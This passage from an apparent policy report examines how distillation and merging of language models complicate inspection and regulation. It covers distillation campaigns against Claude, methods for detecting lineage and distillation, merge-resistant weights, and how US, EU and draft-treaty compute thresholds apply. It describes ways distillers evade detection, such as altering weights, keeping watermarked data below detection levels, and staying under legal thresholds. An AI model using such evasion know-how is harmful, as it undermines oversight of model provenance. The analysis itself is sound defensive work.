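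EconoTimes reports that, according to early results Anthropic published in October, the company's safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and some developers had to change their software. If the first figure holds up, the safeguards have a large effect and cause little disruption. But Anthropic measured that effect on its own service, and presumably only for the campaigns it knows about.

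The three agencies recommend that companies share what they learn, because no single company can see the whole of a campaign that involves several providers. They also suggest giving suspected distillers weaker answers without telling them. SecureWorld objects that a busy legitimate customer can look like a distiller and might get worse service without knowing. The agencies want companies to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently, and to tell them of any change. Otherwise, an evaluator could unknowingly receive weaker answers and underestimate the model.

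Withholding a model protects it better than any of these measures. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But most companies need to sell access to their best models to pay for them, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop doing so. Toner warns that measures aimed only at distillation could hurt American companies' sales or draw staff away from worse threats, such as the theft of weights. She prefers measures that help against several threats, including clearer antitrust rules that would let companies share more information about attacks.

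### What this means for inspection

Distillation can quickly make an inspector's findings out of date. CAISI and UK AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic reports that before Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers wrote hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American company's leading model. The tests of GLM-5.2 could not have measured what GLM-5.3 learned from those solutions.

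Inspectors can see that GLM-5.3 is a new model and test it again. They get no such signal when a company updates a model on its own servers without renaming it, or when someone downloads GLM-5.2 and trains a private copy. Some student models are never released to the public, and foreign inspectors are unlikely to see those used in Chinese defence systems. Reuters found more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on military uses of AI, and AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train such systems.

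The evidence is also split between the two countries. American authorities can ask an American provider which questions a suspicious customer sent, but they can't examine a Chinese company's unreleased model or its training data. Chinese authorities can examine both but have no access to the American teacher model or the provider's records. To see the whole process, the two governments would have to share information about an activity that one of them calls theft. Inspecting the teacher alone isn't enough, because safeguards on its individual outputs don't fully prevent restricted skills from transferring to a student model.

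Distillation from a closed model leaves more evidence than merging, which a person can do unnoticed on a private computer. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax was targeting. A provider that shared such findings with an inspector could tell them what to test for when the model appeared. But the warning covers only the first model trained on the provider's outputs. As CNAS notes, other Chinese developers can then distil from that model, and if its weights are public they can do so on their own machines, where the American provider has no records.

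An inspector who tests a model through a company's website or paid service also cannot be sure which model is answering. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and that Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, an inspector testing one of these services could have been measuring Claude without knowing it, and might have credited the Chinese model with skills it did not yet have. Testing the weights directly avoids this mistake, but the developer must either publish them or give the inspector access.

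## Tracing a model's parents from its weights

An inspector who has a model's weights can test what the model does, and can also compare the weights with those of other models to find out where they came from. If the model turned out to be a merge of a chemistry specialist and a planning specialist, the inspector would know to test it on tasks that need both skills. If a model proved dangerous, the inspector could identify its descendants and test those next.

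Inspectors mostly have to rely on developers to disclose a model's parents. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, and its field for naming a parent is optional and unchecked. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count by other researchers in which over 60% of the models had no stated parent.

Disputes over a model's origin have been hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A statistic calculated from the two models' weights correlated at 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. To make such checks routine, two independent researchers, Bin Adil and Aamir, wrote modelDNA, a free program that compares a model with 37 well-known base models and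 estimates how likely it is to descend from each.

### What a fingerprint contains

modelDNA reads only part of a model. A file of weights starts with an index of what is stored where, so the program can fetch selected pieces. For a model with 7 billion parameters it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes two minutes on an ordinary connection and needs no graphics chip. The resulting fingerprint has four parts:

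- The spread (standard deviation) of the weights in each layer, which forms a curve from the first layer to the last. The curve keeps its shape through fine-tuning and even long further training.
- The short lists of numbers that rescale or shift the signals inside each layer.
- Samples of individual weights, in 32 blocks of 16,384 from each large matrix (a rectangular table of weights). A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original on these samples, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.
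- The largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in its main directions. They stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the weights.

The sampled positions depend only on a matrix's role, layer and size, so the program reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. A statistical formula turns the four comparisons into a probability. The program names a parent only if the probability is at least 90%, and labels a probability between 50% and 90% suggestive. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

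### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model is close to a weighted sum of its parents. If the program samples all the models at the same positions, the merged model's sample is therefore the same weighted sum of the parents' samples. Write *x*₀ for the base model's sample, *x*_A and *x*_B for the parents' samples and *y* for the merged model's. Then

y ≈ α₀ · x₀ + α_A · x_A + α_B · x_B, where α₀ + α_A + α_B = 1.

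A least-squares fit finds the proportions that make the squared differences between the two sides add up to as little as possible. The condition that the proportions sum to one is essential. Fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the base and both parents point in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.99 or higher. Very different proportions then fit almost equally well, and tiny errors decide between them. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α_A − α_B solves this, because the base drops out of the right-hand side:

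y − x₀ ≈ α_A · τ_A + α_B · τ_B.

Only the task vectors remain there, and these usually point in very different directions.

The three-weight models from the earlier example of interference can illustrate the calculation. The base is (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), and the task vectors are τ_A = (0.4, 0, −0.1) and τ_B = (0, 0.4, 0.3). The full weights of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their task vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.15. Suppose an inspector finds a merged model with the weights (1.24, −0.34, 2.06).

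1. Subtracting the base leaves (0.24, 0.16, 0.06).
2. Only A changed the first weight, so 0.4 · α_A = 0.24 and α_A = 0.6.
3. Only B changed the second weight, so 0.4 · α_B = 0.16 and α_B = 0.4.
4. The third weight is a check: 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, as it should be.
5. The base's own share is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.

Real merges never fit exactly. If the third weight were 2.10, no proportions would match all three weights, and the best fit would be 0.58 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.03 for the base. TIES and DARE cause such errors because they discard some entries of the task vectors, but the errors mostly cancel across hundreds of thousands of sampled weights.

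A missing candidate distorts the result more. An inspector who knew about A but not B would get 0.53 for A and 0.47 for the base, with 45% of the squared change in the weights unexplained. The unexplained part could come from a second parent or from further training, and the inspector couldn't tell which from the fit alone.

To decide whether a model is a merge, modelDNA calculates what fraction of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture of parents. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge that was later fine-tuned scores about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tuned model that is merely related to the candidates scores about 0.25. The program classifies a model as a merge at 0.30 or above. The margin is thin, and heavier fine-tuning after a merge could probably push a real merge below the threshold.

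### Results on real models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models whose publishers document their parentage, comparing them with eight candidate parents. They left two models out of the scoring because they expected inconclusive results for them. The program identified the right parent for all of the other 13 and produced no false positives among 107 wrong pairings. The weakest correct match had a probability of 94%, and the strongest wrong one had 66%.

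The benchmark is too small to show that errors are rare. At 95% confidence, 13 successes out of 13 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 79%, and no errors in 107 pairings are consistent with a false-positive rate of almost 3%.

One of the two models left out was SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The program found no match because it can't line up models with different numbers of layers. For the same reason, it rejects merges made by stacking layers, such as Sakana AI's 10-billion-parameter model.

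To test decomposition, Bin Adil and Aamir used merges whose makers had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combines three models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, so the largest error was 0.011. NeuralPipe-7B mixes two models in shares that change from layer to layer, and the recovered shares for its attention matrices correlated with the published ones at 0.999.

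The result for a third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, depended heavily on the list of candidate parents. When the list contained its real parent, Monarch-7B, and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When the list contained earlier ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the fit gave one of them a share of 0.44, which looks precise but doesn't correspond to any actual merge recipe.

The program also gave Monarch-7B a score of 0.22, below the threshold for calling it a merge, because two of the model's parents had nearly the same task vector and DARE had added random changes about as large as the task vectors. The first scan has a bigger gap, because it flags a likely merge only when a model matches two families, and most successful merges combine models from one family. It identified AlphaMonarch-7B, for example, only as a relative of Mistral. In practice, an inspector would have to suspect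 a merge and name the likely parents before the program could confirm it.

Even so, scanning is fast enough to help decide which models to test. Nobody could run a full set of capability tests on three million models of this size, but 100 ordinary computers could fingerprint them all in about 40 days, at two minutes per model.

### Other tests of descent

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether two models started from separate random weights. If they did, their hidden units are in unrelated orders, so unit 17 in one model should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit there. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so related models still correspond unit by unit. The test pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model, then checks how well the pairing preserves the original order.

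The result is an exact p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would match at least this well. This is an advantage over modelDNA, whose probabilities come from a formula fitted to artificial examples. An authority that has to justify an accusation could set the false-alarm rate in advance. The test also works after heavy further training. It linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens.

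This version fails if someone reorders the model's units. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that realigns the units first, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can compare models of different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A test like this could probably trace stacked models that modelDNA has to reject.

Both methods need the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers, so it also works on models that companies keep on their own servers. The suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated control models all get the same short random prompts. If the suspect's next token matches the possible parent's significantly more often than it matches any control's, the test counts the suspect as a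 descendant. The test can miss a real relationship after long further training, and it can wrongly link two models built separately for the same specialised job.

None of these tests establishes which of two related models came first, because similarity is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., September 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family. For each of the two possible parents, it measures the cosine between the changes that lead to the other two models, and the one with the lower cosine is the parent. In the three-weight example, the changes from the base to A and to B have a cosine of −0.15. The changes from A to the base and to B have a cosine of 0.70, because both undo A's fine-tuning.

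The method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs among 176 language models when it used one extra model per decision. Averaging over every available relative raised the figure to 99.4%. The method also correctly places a merged model as a descendant of its base about 96% of the time, but it doesn't identify the models that went into the merge. Li and colleagues scored these results against relationships taken from Hugging Face's own descriptions, some of which may be wrong.

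They also reran the output-based test on their own collection, where it did better than in the original study.

| Test | Needs | Real relationships found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir (modelDNA) | Weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 wrong pairings |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 69 of 69 | Rate chosen by the user |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | 80–90% | 5–10% of the matches reported |
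| The same test, rerun by Li and colleagues | Answers | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs |

At a rate of one false alarm in 2,400, screening three million models for descendants of a single base would wrongly flag about 1,250 of them. These tests are better suited to checking a specific suspicion, or to choosing models for closer study, than to proving from a scan alone that a model descends from the base.

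### Detecting distillation from behaviour

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a student's weights descend from its own base model and not from its teacher. A scan of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student should correctly identify Qwen2.5-32B as the parent but not reveal that R1 had taught it contest mathematics. Zhu and colleagues define a student and its teacher as independent if their weights started separately. A clean result from a lineage test is therefore not evidence about what a model has learned from other models.

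Evidence of distillation has to come from what the student writes or finds likely. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how well the student predicts text by each candidate teacher, and compare this with an earlier version of the same model:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student,

where the loss is the average prediction error per token. The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source. The comparison matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. Without it, the method never picked the right teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120B.

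With it, the method found the right teacher among four candidates for all 19 students the team had trained. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models, including DeepSeek's six students. In one experiment, the right teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

An inspector would more often need to know whether a model learned from any of the candidates at all, and the method is much weaker at this. It needs a threshold for how large a lead the top candidate must have, and the right threshold varies by teacher. On the models the team had trained, accuracy was 82.9% for new students of the teachers used to set the threshold and 60.5% for students of other teachers, compared with 50% for guessing.

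The method also depends on the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues compared the R1 students with only R1's final answers, the method never identified the teacher. Outside inspectors see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so they would have trouble using the method to test for distillation from Claude, though Anthropic has the full traces. When the team tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the method ranked R1 well above the other candidate teachers. They treat this result as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from each other.

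Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, dropped the need for an earlier version of the model. Their method, SCOUT, uses only text:

1. Replace each word in the answers with its part of speech, and count the sequences of three to five.
2. Average these counts into a profile for each candidate teacher, and discard patterns that all the candidates use about equally.
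3. Measure how far the suspect's answers are from each profile.
4. Adjust for how close each candidate is to the others, so that a teacher with an ordinary style doesn't seem close to everyone.

They tested SCOUT on twelve models that various groups had made by further training DeepSeek's two smallest students. SCOUT attributed all twelve to R1 on each of two mathematics and two conversation question sets. Rawat and colleagues' method did equally well in mathematics, but it attributed none of the twelve to R1 on one conversation set and four on the other. When it used an already distilled model as the earlier version, its mathematics score fell to three of twelve.

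SCOUT's results are impressive but narrow, since all twelve models come from one teacher and two students. SCOUT can also fail to identify any parent, and Jang and colleagues stress that this result doesn't rule one out.

Two methods from 2025 have even narrower support. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses patterns in how a model divides work among its specialist parts. It reports 100% accuracy with R1 as the teacher, but only in a small test. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare an open-weight student's outputs with those of a teacher they can only query, and tested this on image models.

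A company can make detection easier by watermarking its model's text. A watermark uses a secret key to steer the random choice among likely words, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Student models trained on the text pick up a faint trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, October 2026) presents a stronger test for this trace. The test compares the suspect model's text with text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text has a one in a thousand chance of matching the real key best.

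At that strict level, the test caught 79% of 1,200 students when each word's pattern depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the task anyway. The best earlier test caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two settings.

Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, note that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so the test could soon matter in the dispute over Chinese distillation. But it does no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training answers carry the watermark, and a developer that combines several teachers with its own data could easily stay below that. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning traces also reduced detection to chance, while reinforcement learning barely affected it. Only the teacher's owner, or someone it authorises, has the key.

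All of these tests work best when no one is trying to hide a model's parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate changes to the weights can defeat three of modelDNA's four signals, and Nikolić and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their study. Failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model is original, although a match is good evidence of descent.

### Weights that resist merging

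A developer can also try to prevent merges instead of tracing them afterwards. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeGuard, a method that alters a fine-tuned model before release so that it works normally alone but fails in a merge. MergeGuard first trains the model further with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the new skill thinly over many weights. It then picks out influential weights, avoiding the layers the model most depends on, and subtracts their task-vector entries. The model still works alone because the skill is so spread out, but merging dilutes what remains of the skill and mixes it with conflicting changes from the other parent.

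On eight image-recognition tasks, MergeGuard cut the average accuracy of merged models from 84.47% to 40.26%, below the 65.12% that the base model scores without any fine-tuning. Language models lost even more accuracy. A merged Gemma 2 model solved 1.52% of school mathematics problems, compared with 69.6% without MergeGuard. Two attempts to undo the protection on the image models raised average accuracy to at most 64.64%, about the same as the base model.

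The protection also makes the owner's model less accurate. Chen and colleagues report a loss of under 1.5%, but their own results on the eight image tasks show an average loss of 1.8 percentage points, and more than four points on two of them. An earlier method, PaRaMS, rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so the owner's model loses no accuracy. However, merged models still averaged about 63% on the same image tasks, compared with 40% under MergeGuard. *Model Unmerging* (2025) also manipulates the weights of a finished model. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) builds in resistance during fine-tuning, so it also protects models released as small adapters, which PaRaMS can't. Methods that rearrange weights probably also make a model harder to link to its base, which would help prevent merging but hinder tracing.

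MergeGuard's main weakness for enforcement is that the owner has to apply it before release, so it doesn't protect models already online. Someone who finds one parent protected can also look for another with a similar skill. Many developers who publish weights want others to build on them, and MergeGuard would block useful merges too, including those that restore a model's refusals.

The protection doesn't stop distillation either, because a protected model still answers questions nearly as well as before, and those answers can be used to train another model. Chen and colleagues assume that anyone who merges models can't afford to distil them, but training a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 of R1's solutions took roughly six hours on one chip.

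## How New York, the European Union and a draft treaty treat distilled and merged models

Whether a law on advanced AI covers a model often depends on how much computing went into training it. A developer can estimate that amount before training begins, without tracing the models it came from or testing its skills. But distillation and merging give models new skills for very little computing, so coverage depends heavily on which computing counts under the law: only the last step, that step plus the base model's training, or both of these plus the teacher's training.

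New York and the European Union count in different ways. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a treaty with much lower limits. None of the three sets of rules would normally require anyone to inspect the distilled and merged models made by DeepSeek, SCB 10X and Sakana AI.

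### New York's clause on distilled models

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two definitions of a frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million, or
- a model made by distilling a model of that kind, if the computing cost for the distilled model exceeded $5 million.

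The act defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller model similar capabilities. It calculated computing cost from the final training run, at average American cloud prices. A developer could therefore leave out the cost of failed attempts and the price of the larger model's output.

The models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 fall far outside this clause. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of New York's threshold. R1 was therefore not a frontier model, and nothing distilled from it could become one under the second definition. Fine-tuning the largest distilled model also cost only about $5,000 to $7,500, less than a six-hundredth of the $5 million the clause requires.

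A developer could do a lot of distillation before reaching the $5 million limit. At $2 an hour, that money pays for 2.5 million hours on an H100, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. This is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter student on 8.6 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as in DeepSeek's whole set of samples.

Even the largest campaign that Anthropic has described might have stayed under $5 million. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude come to at most 3.8 trillion tokens at the lengths Nathan Lambert assumed. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

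6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

which costs about $1.2 million at the same prices. The answer could change if a company mixed the teacher's text into a full pre-training run, because the cost of the whole run might then count.

The clause also did little to regulate companies that distil other developers' models. The act's duties applied to large developers, which it defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause mainly affected large companies that make smaller versions of their own best models.

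### What the amendment changed

In March 2026 New York replaced the whole article with a new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It drops the clause on distillation and the tests based on computing cost. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review reports that Hochul negotiated the revenue test to bring New York into line with California.

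Under the new text, a model's total operations include those used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. This could in principle cover a lightly modified version of a very large open-weight model. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Someone who downloads two such models and merges them has used almost none, so they have no duties under the act.

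The clause hardly covered outsiders, so dropping it made little difference to them. It matters more for the leading companies' own small models. Suppose a company distils its flagship into a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, for well over $5 million. The first version would have required the company to publish a safety and security protocol for the small model before releasing it. Under the amended act, the small model doesn't count as a frontier model.

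The amendment also removed a requirement that was more useful against distillation and merging than the clause itself. The first version required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a frontier model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in ways that raise the risk of serious harm. This made the developer of a parent or teacher model partly responsible for models derived from it. The amended text requires developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't list these tests. It also omits the earlier ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

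### Students of models below the threshold

Both versions depend on the most capable models needing more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many no longer do. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic added that many took considerably fewer, and that the figures include reinforcement learning. A commenter who replied to the post guesses that Anthropic's largest recent models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶.

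If a company distils a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the student isn't a frontier model under the first version of the RAISE Act, whatever the distillation costs, because the teacher isn't one. Under the amended version, the teacher's size doesn't matter, and the student counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Neither version covers the student unless its training takes more computing than the teacher's did.

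If the teacher is above the threshold, a developer's duties can differ between the two versions. A company that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models, and then spent $10 million distilling one of them, would have had duties for the student under the first version but has none under the second. If it had spent only $1 million on the distillation, it would have no duties for the student under either version.

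Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

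A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more teachers, which matters if inspectors want to know what skills could spread from them. But it wouldn't cover R1, and it is still about 2,000 times the computing DeepSeek used to fine-tune its largest student. A threshold low enough to cover such students would also cover a very large number of harmless models.

### What the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the usual threshold for these lighter duties at 10²³ FLOP, for models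 that generate language, or images or video from text.

The guidelines also explain what a developer should add up to check a model against the higher threshold:

- All computing that directly changes the model's weights counts, including fine-tuning.
- Generating private training data counts, including answers that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count.
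- If a developer merges existing weights or starts from them, the computing that trained those weights counts.
- Generating data that anyone can access need not count, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.
- Training the teacher model used in distillation need not count.

R1's 70-billion-parameter student shows how this works. The largest item is the training of its Llama base. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. If Meta trained the 70B base on as much text, that took

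6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Fine-tuning on R1's samples adds at most 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the base's training. DeepSeek did not have to buy answers, and generating the samples it kept took only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. R1's own training adds nothing to the total, which stays at about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two thirds of the threshold, and would have been almost the same with a far stronger teacher.

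Because public data is exempt, two identical student models can have different computing totals. The computing used to generate a teacher's traces counts if the developer generates them privately, but not if someone else publishes the same traces, as happened with the set the Thai team used. A company that buys answers from a closed model should count the computing behind them, because the data is private, but it usually doesn't know how large the teacher is. The Commission asks for estimates within 30%, which would be hard to achieve for this part of the total.

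The guidelines treat merging more strictly than distillation, because they count the parents' compute toward the merged model's total. This is sensible, since the parents' skills are in their weights and a merged model shouldn't be treated as if it took no compute to make. But most merges that work combine models with a shared base, and the guidelines don't explain how to count the base's compute. The Thai model, for example, has two parents built on the same Llama base. If the base counts once, the total is about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it counts once for each parent, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model passes the threshold. Counting it once seems right, since Meta trained the base only once.

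### The one-third rule

The Commission uses a separate test, not the 10²⁵ total, to decide who has duties for a model that outsiders modify. The person who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

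A person who doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure may use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not.

None of the earlier cases comes close to its threshold. A third of the 70B base's training compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 400 times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune that student. The Thai team's whole run took less than a ten-thousandth of the same threshold. Sakana AI's search took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/7,400 of the lower fallback figure. Most of that compute went into scoring candidates, and it is debatable whether that counts as training. Merging models by hand, without a search, takes almost no compute.

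The Commission set the limit as a proportion of the original computing because training on a given amount of extra data takes more computing in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It expected that a modification using a third of the original computing would change a model significantly, and that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk. This is a reasonable argument that large modifications need a new provider, but it doesn't show that small ones are harmless. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-32B made Qwen much better at mathematics, and took at most about a quarter of one percent of the computing in the one-third test, if Alibaba trained the base model on as much text as Meta used.

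Under this rule, someone can merge very large models into one above the threshold for systemic risk without having to assess it. Suppose they merge two open-weight models that each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The merged model is above the threshold because the computing used to train the original models counts toward its total. But the person who merged them used far less than a third of that computing, so by the usual test they aren't a provider and don't have to assess the new model. The original providers, who didn't make the merged model, must keep assessing their own models and could try to anticipate such merges.

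A company that merges or distils its own models gets no such exemption. The Commission names distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose model has systemic risk must keep assessing it through all these changes, even after release. If the model is above the threshold, this covers much of Cohere's merging of specialist models trained from its own base.

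The one-third figure is only an indication, and the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission could decide that a merge changed a model's capabilities enough to create a new provider. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission thought that few modifications met the one-third test in 2025, and it left room to revise its approach. The guidelines predate the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that aims to make the AI Act simpler to carry out. The regulation has applied since July 27, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

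Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models, order models recalled from the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that in practice the EU's AI Office has relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. This approach works with a few large providers but is less suited to people who upload merged models, whom the AI Office may never have heard of.

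### A treaty with much lower limits

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits on training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, training needs no approval or monitoring.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it needs approval, and the coalition monitors it.
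- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition prohibits it.

The draft lowers the prohibition threshold to 10²³ FLOP for post-training, or further training of an existing model. The coalition would also ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The chip limit backs up the limits on training. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone with a private cluster of that size could therefore break the monitoring rule (10²² FLOP) in 18 days and the limit on post-training (10²³) in six months, but would need five years to pass the general limit (10²⁴).

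The table applies these limits to the earlier cases. The last column shows the results if the coalition also counts the base model's training. Where the table gives a single figure, that figure is again based on the assumption that each company trained its base model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Model | Last step alone (FLOP) | Share of the 10²² limit | Time on 16 H100s | Total including the base (FLOP) |
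|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 32B student | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 17–25% | 3–4 days | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| R1's 70B student | 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ | 36–54% | 7–10 days | About 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Thai reasoning model | At most 2 × 10²⁰ | At most 2% | 4 hours | About 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Japanese mathematics merge | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05% | About 8 hours | Probably 10²²–10²⁴ |

The Japanese search needs less computing than the Thai run but takes longer, because chips are slow at generating text. The search's total computing is uncertain because it depends on how much text Mistral trained the base model on. Training a 7B model passes 10²² FLOP after 240 billion tokens and 10²⁴ only after 24 trillion.

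If the limits apply to each training run separately, all four models fall below the monitored range, and anyone could make them on 16 private chips within two weeks. Training R1 would be illegal because it took four times the upper limit, but training its students would not require approval. If the limits include earlier training, they would prohibit both students, the Thai model, and even a one-hour fine-tuning run on any modern 70B base model, even if its purpose is harmless.

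So how the definition of a training run treats earlier training matters much more than how it treats merging. A definition limited to gradient updates would exclude the Japanese search, and even one that covered any search over weights would count it at only 1/2,000 of the lowest limit. No workable limit on computing would catch that search. It took 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 performs in about three hours at 40% of peak speed, and lowering the threshold that far would make most ordinary work with language models subject to approval.

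### Why the draft limits computing

The treaty's limits apply to training rather than to capabilities because developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A test of the finished model might come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, the coalition would have to control its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues think that would require more invasive measures. They also argue that chips are comparatively easy to monitor, since they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

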